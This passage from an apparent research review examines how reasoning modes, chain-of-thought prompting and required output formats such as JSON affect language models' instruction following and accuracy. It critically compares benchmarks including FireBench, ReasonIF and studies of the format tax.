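To find out which tasks benefited from thinking, the researchers sorted new instructions into 20 categories of 200 each and compared the two trained models directly. The thinking model did well in marketing, health, language and translation, research, and mathematics, but the ranking of the categories changed a lot with the judge and the thought prompt. The researchers report consistent improvement in mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation, so the results do not support the claim that thinking helps most on the most open-ended tasks.

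Some of the method's outputs also failed to separate the thoughts from the response as the prompt required. The researchers used such outputs as bad examples in training and sampled again when one occurred during evaluation, so the win rates leave out some failures to follow a fixed format.

Theory so far offers little help with open-ended tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as choosing a path through a tree of plausible steps. Its analysis covers tasks with a limited set of valid answers, such as logic, mathematics and code, and according to the paper may not fully apply to creative writing.

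### Fixed instructions that gain from reasoning

A newer benchmark, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence against the idea that chain-of-thought reasoning generally makes models worse at following fixed instructions. In its conversations, the user adds requirements over up to ten turns, and the final response must satisfy all of them. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks with format constraints that a program checks. The other has 1,471 tasks built mainly around open-ended instructions, such as keeping a tone or writing for a given audience, and language models do most of the judging.

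Qwen3.5 27B met every constraint in 37.6% of tasks with reasoning, up from 22.3% without it. The 22.3% matches the model's result on the program-checked tasks, so the gain of about 15 points is on format constraints. It is much larger than any overall change Senthil Kumar measured on IFEval.

The constraints may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues took them from IFBench, and one of their examples requires several keywords, each a given number of times. This takes the kind of counting and planning that thinking also improved in Qwen3. Instructions like "nothing else" count for less in ComplexIF. Six constraint types that allow no other text are never combined with another constraint, and Xu and colleagues dropped four types because they didn't fit free-form topics or other constraints. A model could therefore improve a lot on ComplexIF and still get worse at bare-output formats.

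The benchmark also suggests that format constraints and open-ended instructions require somewhat different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models on the program-checked tasks, with 48.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the open-ended tasks. But Claude had an advantage on the open-ended tasks, because Xu and colleagues used it to write them, kept only those it solved at least once in eight tries, and made it one of the three judges. Changing the judge changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, so a modest effect of reasoning on these tasks would be hard to measure.

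### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Thinking LLMs* also includes a small comparison similar to the café example. The researchers gave models the same GSM8K problems twice, once with the original prompt and once with "Output only the number answer." added. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Number only (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answers | 79.2 | 69.7 | −9.5 |
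| Original, thoughts first | 77.1 | 57.2 | −19.9 |
| Trained, direct answers | 77.6 | 51.3 | −26.3 |
| Trained, thoughts first | 78.2 | 21.4 | −56.8 |

Both before and after training, the strict instruction lowered the thinking version's score by about twice as many points as the direct version's. The table doesn't count format violations, so it can't show which model followed the format better, and the difference is weaker support for the argument than it appears. The original model, told to output only a number, still wrote out arithmetic in its answers, including "16 - 3 - 4 = 9.9 * 2 = 18". Some of its 69.7% may therefore come from breaking the instruction. The trained thinking model may have scored so badly because it followed the instruction and no longer calculated in its response. It could have done the sums in its thoughts, but only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics,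 so it may not have learned to.

Lei and colleagues counted added text and rewrote the same questions in different forms. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer in 62.5% of replies when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, in 10.5% when the question was multiple choice, and in none when it had to produce the number itself. But the prompt for this test asked for the final answer in a box and didn't ban other text, so the additions were not violations.

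In another part of the study, the prompt did ban reasoning: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Across six models, visible reasoning still appeared in 0.12% of replies to yes/no questions, 5.39% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 62% of replies to mathematics problems without answer options. These figures come from different sets of questions, but the pattern resembles Dai and Fan's result that models add text when they have to derive the required form. The mathematics problems are open only in that they give the model no options to choose from; unlike a request for café names, each has one correct answer.

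No published study seems to have given models fixed and open-ended instructions for the same task, with and without reasoning, and counted the violations. The claim that reasoning harms compliance with fixed instructions more than with open-ended ones is therefore an inference from studies that used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

Researchers could test this directly by writing a few hundred requests like the café one in both forms, running one model on them with thinking on and off, and removing the reasoning traces. They could then count the opening sentences, remarks and extra items in all four sets of final answers. Counting additions instead of violations would make the two forms comparable. If thinking increased additions under both forms, the argument would hold. If it increased them only under the open-ended form, the model would be adapting its answer to the instruction,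 and the extra violations of fixed formats would need another explanation.

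## Tests modelled on business use, and instructions that cover the reasoning itself

IFEval attaches its rules to requests for texts such as essays, letters and advertisements. Businesses more often need a model to fill in a JSON record, sort a table or answer a customer within set limits. Two benchmarks from early 2026 use tasks of this kind, and both papers conclude that reasoning models generally follow instructions better. This conclusion may not contradict the losses on IFEval, because most of the comparisons behind it are between models with different training, and in one of the studies the reasoning models scored lower on format.

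### FireBench

Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, tested 11 models on 2,470 tasks based on how companies use language models through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The tasks fall into six categories:

- Output format: answer a question or solve a coding problem in a stated format.
- Ordered responses: collect 10 to 15 details from a simulated customer, one question at a time and in a set order.
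- Ranking: sort a table and copy out the top rows exactly.
- Overconfidence: decline questions the model can't answer, without declining those it can.
- Positive content: include every required element.
- Negative content: leave out every forbidden element.

Programs check the first three categories, and GPT-4.1 judges the last two. For the three models that come in both reasoning and non-reasoning versions, the table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the reasoning version scored.

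| Category | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 235B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | 1,300 | −1.1 | −25.7 | −2.0 |
| Ordered responses | 200 | +1.0 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Ranking | 200 | +77.0 | +38.0 | +64.0 |
| Overconfidence | 370 | +5.3 | −2.2 | −32.8 |
| Positive content | 200 | +16.0 | −1.5 | −9.0 |
| Negative content | 200 | +1.5 | −9.3 | −8.5 |
| Overall | 2,470 | +14.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

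The reasoning version has the higher overall score in all three pairs, but for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 the lead comes entirely from the ranking category. Averaged over the other five categories, the reasoning version trails by 7.3 points for Qwen3 and 10.9 points for Kimi K2, while GPT-5.1's reasoning version still leads by 4.5 points.

The ranking gains are large, with GPT-5.1 rising from 16.0% to 93.0%. But they are weak evidence about format, because a reply that sorts the rows wrongly fails even if its format is correct.

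### The format scores on their own

| Pair | Non-reasoning version (%) | Reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.6 | 39.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.6 | 54.6 |

Only the Qwen3 gap is large enough to take seriously, because noise could easily produce gaps of one or two points on 1,300 tasks. The published numbers for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 also contain an error. Zhang and colleagues define the overall score as the average of the six categories, but the printed overall scores for these four models differ from that average by up to 1.8 points. The two Qwen3 overall scores match the average.

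It isn't clear why the Qwen3 reasoning version did so badly. The published example prompt tells the model to think step by step and end its response with a single letter in a particular kind of bracket, so it allows extra text before the answer, which is the cause people usually suspect.

Part of the explanation may be habit, because models learn in training to put final answers in a box command with curly brackets. FireBench includes a variant with square brackets. GPT-4.1 and the non-reasoning Qwen3, the two best models on format, both scored 100% with curly brackets but only 53% and 73% with square ones. Reasoning models usually get a lot of training on mathematics problems with boxed answers, so their habit could be stronger. The same breakdown for the reasoning versions would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it.

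The paper calls the three pairs a "controlled comparison", which is too generous because Alibaba released the Qwen3 versions as separately trained models, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K2. The example prompts for format and ranking also tell every model to work step by step, so the non-reasoning versions had a CoT prompt and the reasoning versions had the same prompt plus built-in thinking. No model in these examples was told to answer directly.

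The prompt also makes the ranking result harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the non-reasoning models failed because they lack an explicit chain of thought, but the prompt included an instruction to write one. The models may have skipped it or written a poor one. Counting the replies that contain visible steps would show which happened.

*DisasterBench* (2026) tests a similar use, in which a model plans a series of tool calls. The prompt specifies a fixed JSON schema, and any output that a program can't parse counts as a wrong plan. This scoring is realistic, since a company's software can't use an unreadable plan either, but it combines bad plans and bad JSON in one number. The paper also refers to formatting failures that CoT prompting causes.

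### Counting violations in customer support

In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) used 600 queries from an internal benchmark at Yellow.ai, a company that sells support chatbots. The task is retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives a query, passages from a company's documents, and the rules for one of five support roles, and it has to answer from the passages.

The rules are detailed. The IT support agent, for example, may write at most four sentences and 100 words. It must open with an empathetic acknowledgement, answer briefly and directly, add a link if one applies and end with a follow-up question. The surrounding prompt also requires the whole response to be a JSON object with two fields, the answer and the passages used.

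Claude Sonnet 4 then read each response and listed every rule it judged broken. The totals cover format, tone, scope and procedure together.

| Model | Reasoning | Violations | Per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | yes | 660 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 700 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 731 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 756 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 782 | 1.30 |
| o4-mini | yes | 812 | 1.35 |
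| GPT-5 nano | yes | 848 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 1,061 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 1,077 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | yes | 1,094 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | no | 1,121 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | no | 1,202 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 1,330 | 2.22 |

Thinking models did not always have fewer violations than the others in Tripathi and colleagues' table, although the paper says they "consistently outperform" them. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had fewer violations than every reasoning model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4.1 also had fewer than o4-mini and R1. The reasoning models range from 660 to 1,094 violations, so a buyer would learn more from knowing which model it is than from knowing whether it reasons.

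The useful comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. With a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, violations fell by 108, or 9%. Some of this drop may come from refusals, because the model declined 15% of queries, up from 11%, and a short refusal has fewer chances to break a rule. But there were only about 24 extra refusals, and even if each avoided two violations, the average for a response without thinking, they would account for fewer than half of the 108.

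The paper doesn't break the totals down by type, so we can't tell whether thinking reduced format violations in particular. The judge also has considerable freedom, since it looks for implicit rules as well as stated ones and could count an answer of six sentences and 130 words as one violation or two. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models being judged, and language models are known to favour their own writing.

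Some of the rules may also confuse the models and the judge. The product support agent has to write plain HTML, but the surrounding prompt requires JSON. A model can satisfy both by putting HTML inside the JSON answer field. Tripathi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models, failed to produce the HTML.

### Why the results differ from the IFEval drops

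Three differences could explain why reasoning looks better here than it did when a CoT prompt lowered 13 of 14 models' IFEval scores.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than reasoning, most obviously in training. A newer model may follow instructions better because its developer trained it more heavily to do so. GPT-5 committed 401 fewer violations than R1, another reasoning model, while thinking changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's total by 108. Differences between models can therefore be much larger than the effect of reasoning.

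The business tests also use different constraints, with less weight on rules that a single comma or full stop can break. Sorting a table takes many comparisons, and fitting an acknowledgement, an answer and a question into four sentences takes some planning. Thinking also improved IFEval scores on planning constraints in both Qwen3 and Hunyuan. Where FireBench tests format separately, the reasoning models no longer have an advantage.

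Finally, many of these models are much stronger than the 1-to-8-billion-parameter models with some of the largest IFEval losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a strong model, lost almost nothing under the same CoT prompt.

In these two studies, only the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison comes close to isolating the effect of built-in thinking. Senthil Kumar ran the same kind of test on Qwen3 and Hunyuan. The FireBench pairs and the rest of the Yellow.ai table are useful for choosing a model, but they can't show what would happen if a developer turned thinking on.

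Turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop all reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that a judge still found implicit reasoning in Qwen3-8B's direct outputs on three sets of mathematics and science problems. The judge found none in the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode.

### Current models at different settings

The largest recent gains from reasoning are on IFBench, the harder successor to IFEval. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated ranking from an independent testing company, puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3% at its medium reasoning setting. The reasoning version of the earlier Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%. With reasoning off, both models score below 50%:

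| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (March 2026) | 47.8 | 82.9 | +35.1 |
| Grok 4.3 (April 2026) | 47.6 | 83.3 | +35.7 |

The dates are release dates. The two lower scores come from sites that republish Artificial Analysis' data. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* gives no date for the score, while Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) dates its data to 8 May 2026. The Dataconomy page needs some caution because it also lists a score of 658% on another test, though its IFBench figure is close to the one for Grok 4.20.

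More reasoning doesn't seem to help indefinitely. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3* page lists high, medium, low and non-reasoning settings, but the medium setting leads the IFBench ranking. In a post on the model's release on 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 81% without naming the setting in its comments on instruction following. The difference from 83.3% may reflect the setting or just a new run.

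Grok's 35-point gain with reasoning is ten times the largest loss that Senthil Kumar found on IFEval. It is good evidence that reasoning helps Grok with difficult checkable instructions, many of which need counting or planning. It doesn't show that reasoning helps with "no commas" or "JSON only", because a single score can hide losses on a few types of instruction. Grok's weights are also private, so outsiders can't check whether the reasoning and non-reasoning settings run the same model.

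When a constraint is easy, reasoning may neither help nor hurt. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on NC-Bench's *Matches sentence count*, an undated test with ten scenarios, both with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4 also scored 100% at two reasoning settings. A model that passes all ten scenarios could still have a failure rate of several percent, which would matter to a company sending thousands of requests.

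In Lei and colleagues' October 2026 study, a strict instruction reduced the reasoning that models added to their answers when thinking was off. Across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, the share of bare answers to mathematics problems without answer options rose from almost none to about 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite error. When Lei and colleagues turned off its thinking and told it to think step by step, it still usually gave only the answer to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. That would suit a program that expects one word, but it didn't follow the explicit instruction to reason.

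### Does the trace itself obey instructions?

All the tests so far treat the reasoning trace as something to keep out of the answer. A user can also give instructions about the trace itself, such as to reason in French or in fewer than 80 words. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow these instructions.

Their benchmark has 300 questions from school mathematics, competitions and science, each with one instruction. There are six types:

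- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact disclaimer
- put the reasoning in JSON
- use only capital letters
- use no commas

Six open reasoning models answered the same questions twice, once with the rule applied to the reasoning trace and once with it applied to reasoning written out in the main response. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of responses. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, complied in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of responses.

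None of the six models followed the JSON or capital-letter instructions in any of their reasoning traces. GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time in its main response, so it could write reasoning in JSON. The models followed language instructions most often, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them in its traces.

Some of the 15.6% is probably due to chance. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 ask for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would follow 27% of them by default. Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would stay under them with no instruction at all. A model that reasoned in English and ignored every instruction could score up to about 8% from the language and word-limit instructions together.

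Other failures may come from ambiguous wording. The prompt for the trace includes the instruction "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", and the JSON rule is "When reasoning, your response should be wrapped in JSON format." A model could reasonably apply that rule to the explanation in its response and not to its private trace, which the checker would count as a failure.

In one printed example, Kwon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the sum of 10 and 5 and told it to use fewer than five words when reasoning. The first sentence of its reasoning trace restated this limit and was already too long.

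All six models reason in both runs, so there is no condition without reasoning to compare with, and the gap between 15.6% and 57.3% doesn't measure how much reasoning harms format compliance. In the run with the 57.3% figure, the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning inside special tags in the response. The rule applied to that written-out reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure the format of an ordinary final answer.

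Kwon and colleagues also found that traces complied less often on question sets where the model got fewer answers right. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.784 across the six models. Each model's correlation is based on only five question sets, though, and with so few points, one that high arises by chance more than 5% of the time. They suggest compliance is low because developers reward correct answers during training and pay little attention to the form of the trace. This fits the zeros for JSON and capitals, but they didn't test it.

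### When the format of the trace matters

If software deletes the reasoning trace before anyone sees it, a forbidden comma or lower-case letter in the trace harms nobody. An instruction about the trace's length can still matter, because users often pay for every thinking token.

The other rules matter once the trace goes somewhere:

- **Shown:** a French-speaking student may need to read the steps in French, and a company may want a disclaimer after them.
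- **Logged:** a company may tell the model to keep customers' names out of reasoning that it stores. ReasonIF doesn't test such a rule, but its results are a good reason not to rely on one without checking.
- **Parsed:** an auditing program may expect each step as a JSON record. With compliance at zero, it would fail on every trace from these models.

Kwon and colleagues excluded closed models because, as of October 2025, their APIs did not return the full reasoning traces. Users of those models couldn't parse the full trace or check whether it followed a rule.

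A developer who needs formatted steps would do better to ask for them in the response, where compliance was nearly four times as high as in the reasoning. That is probably enough if the steps are for a student or a customer. An auditor should be more careful, because an explanation written after the reasoning may leave out or change the steps that led to the answer.

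## What a required format does to reasoning, and the effect of separating the two

Most experiments on CoT prompting and output format turn the reasoning on or off and check whether the answer follows the format. Others impose a format, such as JSON, and check whether the model still solves the problem. The drop in performance compared with a free-text answer is called the format tax. This second kind of experiment tests whether reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, and it has led to a simple remedy, which is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies.

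### An early result and a dispute about prompts

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and obtained structured answers in three ways:

- **JSON mode:** an API setting meant to guarantee valid JSON.
- **Format instructions:** the prompt asks for JSON, XML or YAML, and nothing enforces it.
- **Answer, then convert:** the model answers in ordinary language, and a second instruction turns that answer into the format.

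On reasoning tasks, most models did worst in JSON mode and somewhat better with format instructions alone. Converting a free-text answer to the required format afterwards gave almost the same scores as leaving it in free text. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode sometimes improved scores, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

Part of the loss was due more to the order of the fields than to JSON itself. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field, so the model gave its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

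Format violations probably explain another large loss. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on the GSM8K mathematics problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 23% when it also specified a schema. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of the model's JSON outputs on GSM8K caused parsing errors, which could account for most of the drop. They conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses in general, which is fair for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose outputs almost always parsed.

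Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for free text and for JSON were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" but named no tool, listed no fields and did not mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73% and 44% against 41%). Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite Kurt's objection as a reason for their own study, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*.

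Kurt's company, .txt, works on structured generation, so it has an interest in the result. The 4-point lead on the last-letter task is a difference of six questions out of 150. The 73% baseline on that task also came from a prompt that asked for JSON, so Kurt measured the effect of enforcing a format, while Tam and colleagues had mostly measured the effect of asking for one.

### How constrained decoding works

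Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. A grammar, which is a set of rules, defines the permitted outputs. Before each token, software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(x | text so far) = p(x | text so far) × v(x) / Z,

where p is the model's own probability for token x, v(x) is 1 if the grammar allows x and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

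Suppose a user asks for 17 × 6 and the grammar permits only a number. With invented probabilities for three possible first tokens, the calculation is:

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| 102 | 0.24 | yes | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 |
| 96 | 0.06 | yes | 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 |

The constraint guarantees that the output is a number, but it also makes the model answer at once, when it would otherwise most likely have started with "First" and worked through the multiplication. A schema can avoid this by placing a reasoning field before the answer field.

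Constrained decoding also distorts output in a subtler way, because it checks only the next token against the grammar. Suppose the grammar allows two opening tokens, A and B, which the model would choose 90% and 10% of the time. Only 1% of the model's natural continuations after A fit the grammar, while all of those after B do. Constrained decoding still picks A 90% of the time and then forces an unlikely ending. If the model instead wrote complete outputs freely and the software discarded the invalid ones, only about 8% of the remaining outputs would start with A (0.009 out of 0.109). Several research groups have built decoders that come closer to this result. These decoders can remove much of the format tax only if constrained decoding causes much of it.

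### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects. They tested six open-weight models and four API-only models in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The baseline prompt gave the task without requesting a format. The structured outputs had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the models could still work step by step.

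In the main comparison, asking for the format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it.

The averages hide some large decoder effects. On MATH-500 in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when the format was only requested and 12.7 when the software enforced it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. Enforcement nearly doubled the loss for both models. Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The decoder's share of the loss probably depends on the model, the task and the decoding software, so Lee and colleagues' average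 is a poor guide to any single system.

Lee and colleagues point to output length to explain why merely requesting a format can lower accuracy even when the model can still reason. About 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens shorter. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. A shorter output may leave out steps that the model needed.

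The number of changed answers is harder to interpret. Without enforcement, models gave wrong answers in a structured format to 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text, although average accuracy fell by only about four points. The models sampled one answer per question at temperature 1.0, so some of these answers would also have changed in a second free-text run. Repeating the free-text baseline would show how many.

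Scoring matters here as much as it does on IFEval. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points when a program marked the mathematics answers, and 6.6 points when a language model then marked them. About a third of the original loss arose because the program missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup.

### Correct answers in broken formats

Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct even if its format fails. When a parser can't read an output, a second method searches the text for the answer. They report validity separately, and for the six open models with thinking off, the averages across all prompt versions were:

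| Condition | Correct answers (%) | Valid format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5 | |
| Format requested | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7 | 92.2 |

When nothing enforced the format, 44% of the outputs violated it. According to the paper, most of the models still produced valid output at high rates. But three of the six did so in only 36 to 40% of cases.

A study of reasoning can reasonably ignore format failures, but doing so gives a misleading picture of what a program would receive, because the program can't use a correct answer in a broken JSON object. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of outputs would be both valid and correct when the prompt only requests the format, compared with 51% when the format is enforced. A decoder that lowers accuracy by 1.6 points could then still produce far more usable answers.

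These validity figures provide little evidence about whether reasoning causes violations, because they all come from runs with thinking off. The format tax is also a different effect from the violations that CoT prompting causes, since a model can write valid JSON that contains a wrong answer.

### Most newer closed models lose little

Merely asking for a format in the prompt hardly hurt performance in three of the four API models. Averaged over tasks and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points over free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues suggest that a fixed template made the models work through the clues more reliably.

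One of these models, GPT-5.4-nano, did well with enforced JSON, but enforced XML lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which a format checker would accept. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON, which would explain why the previous model handled the same XML prompt much better.

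Nobody outside the companies that develop the newer models can say why these models lose less accuracy than older ones when a format is required. The companies may have trained them specifically on structured output, or the improvement may come with general ability.

### A prose control and a token limit

Asking for JSON usually makes a prompt longer and more demanding, which could lower accuracy by itself. Fan (2026) controlled for this in *Capacity, Not Format* by comparing the JSON prompt with a prose prompt that required the same content under plain headings. Both required a restatement of the problem, the known values, a strategy, checked steps and several other items. A short CoT prompt served as the baseline.

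The accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, averaged over three runs, was:

| Model | Short CoT prompt (%) | Detailed prose (%) | JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's score fell 8 points with the detailed prose and another 28 with JSON, while Sonnet's stayed level. Fan argues that writing valid JSON uses some of a model's capacity, and that only a model with capacity to spare can do so without reasoning worse.

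The output limit of 2,048 tokens explains most of Haiku's loss. 49% of its JSON responses reached the limit before they were complete, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% were cut off and accuracy rose to 84.0%, higher than the 80.7% for detailed prose. Fan doesn't report rerunning the prose prompt with the larger limit, so the 28-point gap can't be used to measure how much JSON lowers Haiku's accuracy.

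The results for GPT-4o-mini better support the capacity explanation. None of its responses reached the limit, and raising the limit increased its JSON score only from 34% to 36%.

Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the test with the full JSON schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, although its scores with the other prompts had barely changed. Fan attributes the difference to changes in the provider's service. If so, the contrast between a strong model that can handle the schema and a weak one that can't depends on when the test took place.

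Fan also reports no parsing failures, but if the JSON didn't parse, the scoring program took the last number in the text, so "no failures" means that the program always found a number. Haiku must have produced dozens of invalid JSON objects, because an object cut off at the token limit is invalid.

The same rule may have hidden other violations. One prompt allowed only `{"answer": <number>}` as output, which leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17%, as expected if it followed the instruction. But the weaker GPT-4o-mini still scored 54%, and Haiku scored 90%. It would be odd for GPT-4o-mini to solve these problems so much better than GPT-4o without writing out steps. It may have written them out before answering, against the instruction, and Fan's accuracy scores wouldn't show this.

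Fan then tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% with the CoT prompt to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.092). A 4-point loss on GPQA was not significant either. Pooling the two results gives p = 0.024, but Fan pooled them after seeing the data, and adding a third benchmark, on which the format made no difference, raises p to 0.17. JSON may slightly reduce Opus's accuracy on hard problems, but the evidence is weak.

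### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. Every format had reasoning followed by an answer, and they repeated the test with differently worded instructions. They report that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks times three formats), each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, format had a significant effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests.

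The claim of "no causal effect" is still too strong. On a test about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and Yuan and colleagues count this as no effect because the difference wasn't significant. If the test can miss an 8-point change, it can't rule out a 4-point loss in accuracy. Several other tasks were too easy to show much harm, with free-text scores of around 95%.

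The size of the schema explains much of the apparent conflict between Fan and Yuan. GPT-4o lost 12 points on hard mathematics with Fan's long schema. With a short one, containing only reasoning and an answer, it scored 58.7%, compared with 56.3% for the CoT prompt. Yuan and colleagues used the same two fields, and in both studies GPT-4o could reason inside a small JSON object with little loss of accuracy.

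These results also conflict little with those of Lee and colleagues, who found losses mostly in smaller open models. Yuan and colleagues found small models more sensitive too, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently resilient.

### Reason first, format afterwards

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting in the same text, separating them should help. With two calls, it works like this:

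1. The first request contains only the problem, and the model solves it in free text.
2. The second request contains the problem, the free-text solution and the format instruction, and the model rewrites the solution in that format.

When the model reasons in one call and formats its answer in a second, the program reads only the second reply, so nothing in the first can break the format. Built-in thinking achieves a similar separation in one call. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose another one-call method, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token that starts constrained decoding.

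Lee and colleagues compared two calls with thinking. On MATH-500, the average change from free text, in percentage points, was:

| Model | One call, thinking off | Two calls, thinking off | One call, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

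The last column compares formatted answers with free text when both are produced with thinking on. Using two calls or turning thinking on removes most of the loss on these problems. Across all three reasoning tasks, two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Thinking improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11.

The format tax is the difference between free-text and formatted accuracy, so it can shrink because free-text accuracy falls. On the logic puzzles, turning thinking on lowered Olmo 3 7B's free-text accuracy from 69.3% to 51.7%. The tax fell from about 4 points to 1, but formatted accuracy also fell by about 14 points. A likely cause is that long reasoning traces hit the 8,192-token output limit before reaching an answer. Developers can catch this kind of drop by comparing final scores as well as the tax.

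Fan tested separation within a single reply by prompting the models to solve the problem in natural language, write a separator and then put the solution into JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for the CoT prompt, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. Fan describes this as recovering about 80% and 87% of the loss, respectively.

Those figures overstate the effect of the separation, because the two-phase prompt also used a much smaller schema. In another part of the study, Haiku scored 86.0% with a schema of similar size and no separate reasoning phase, slightly higher than its two-phase score. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with that schema and 58.3% with an even simpler one. Cutting unnecessary fields could account for all of Haiku's recovery and much of GPT-4o-mini's. A fair test would keep the long schema and change only when the model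 starts to fill it in.

With a single reply, a program also has to strip out the prose before the JSON. Making two calls avoids this but uses roughly twice as many tokens.

### Writing gains less from thinking

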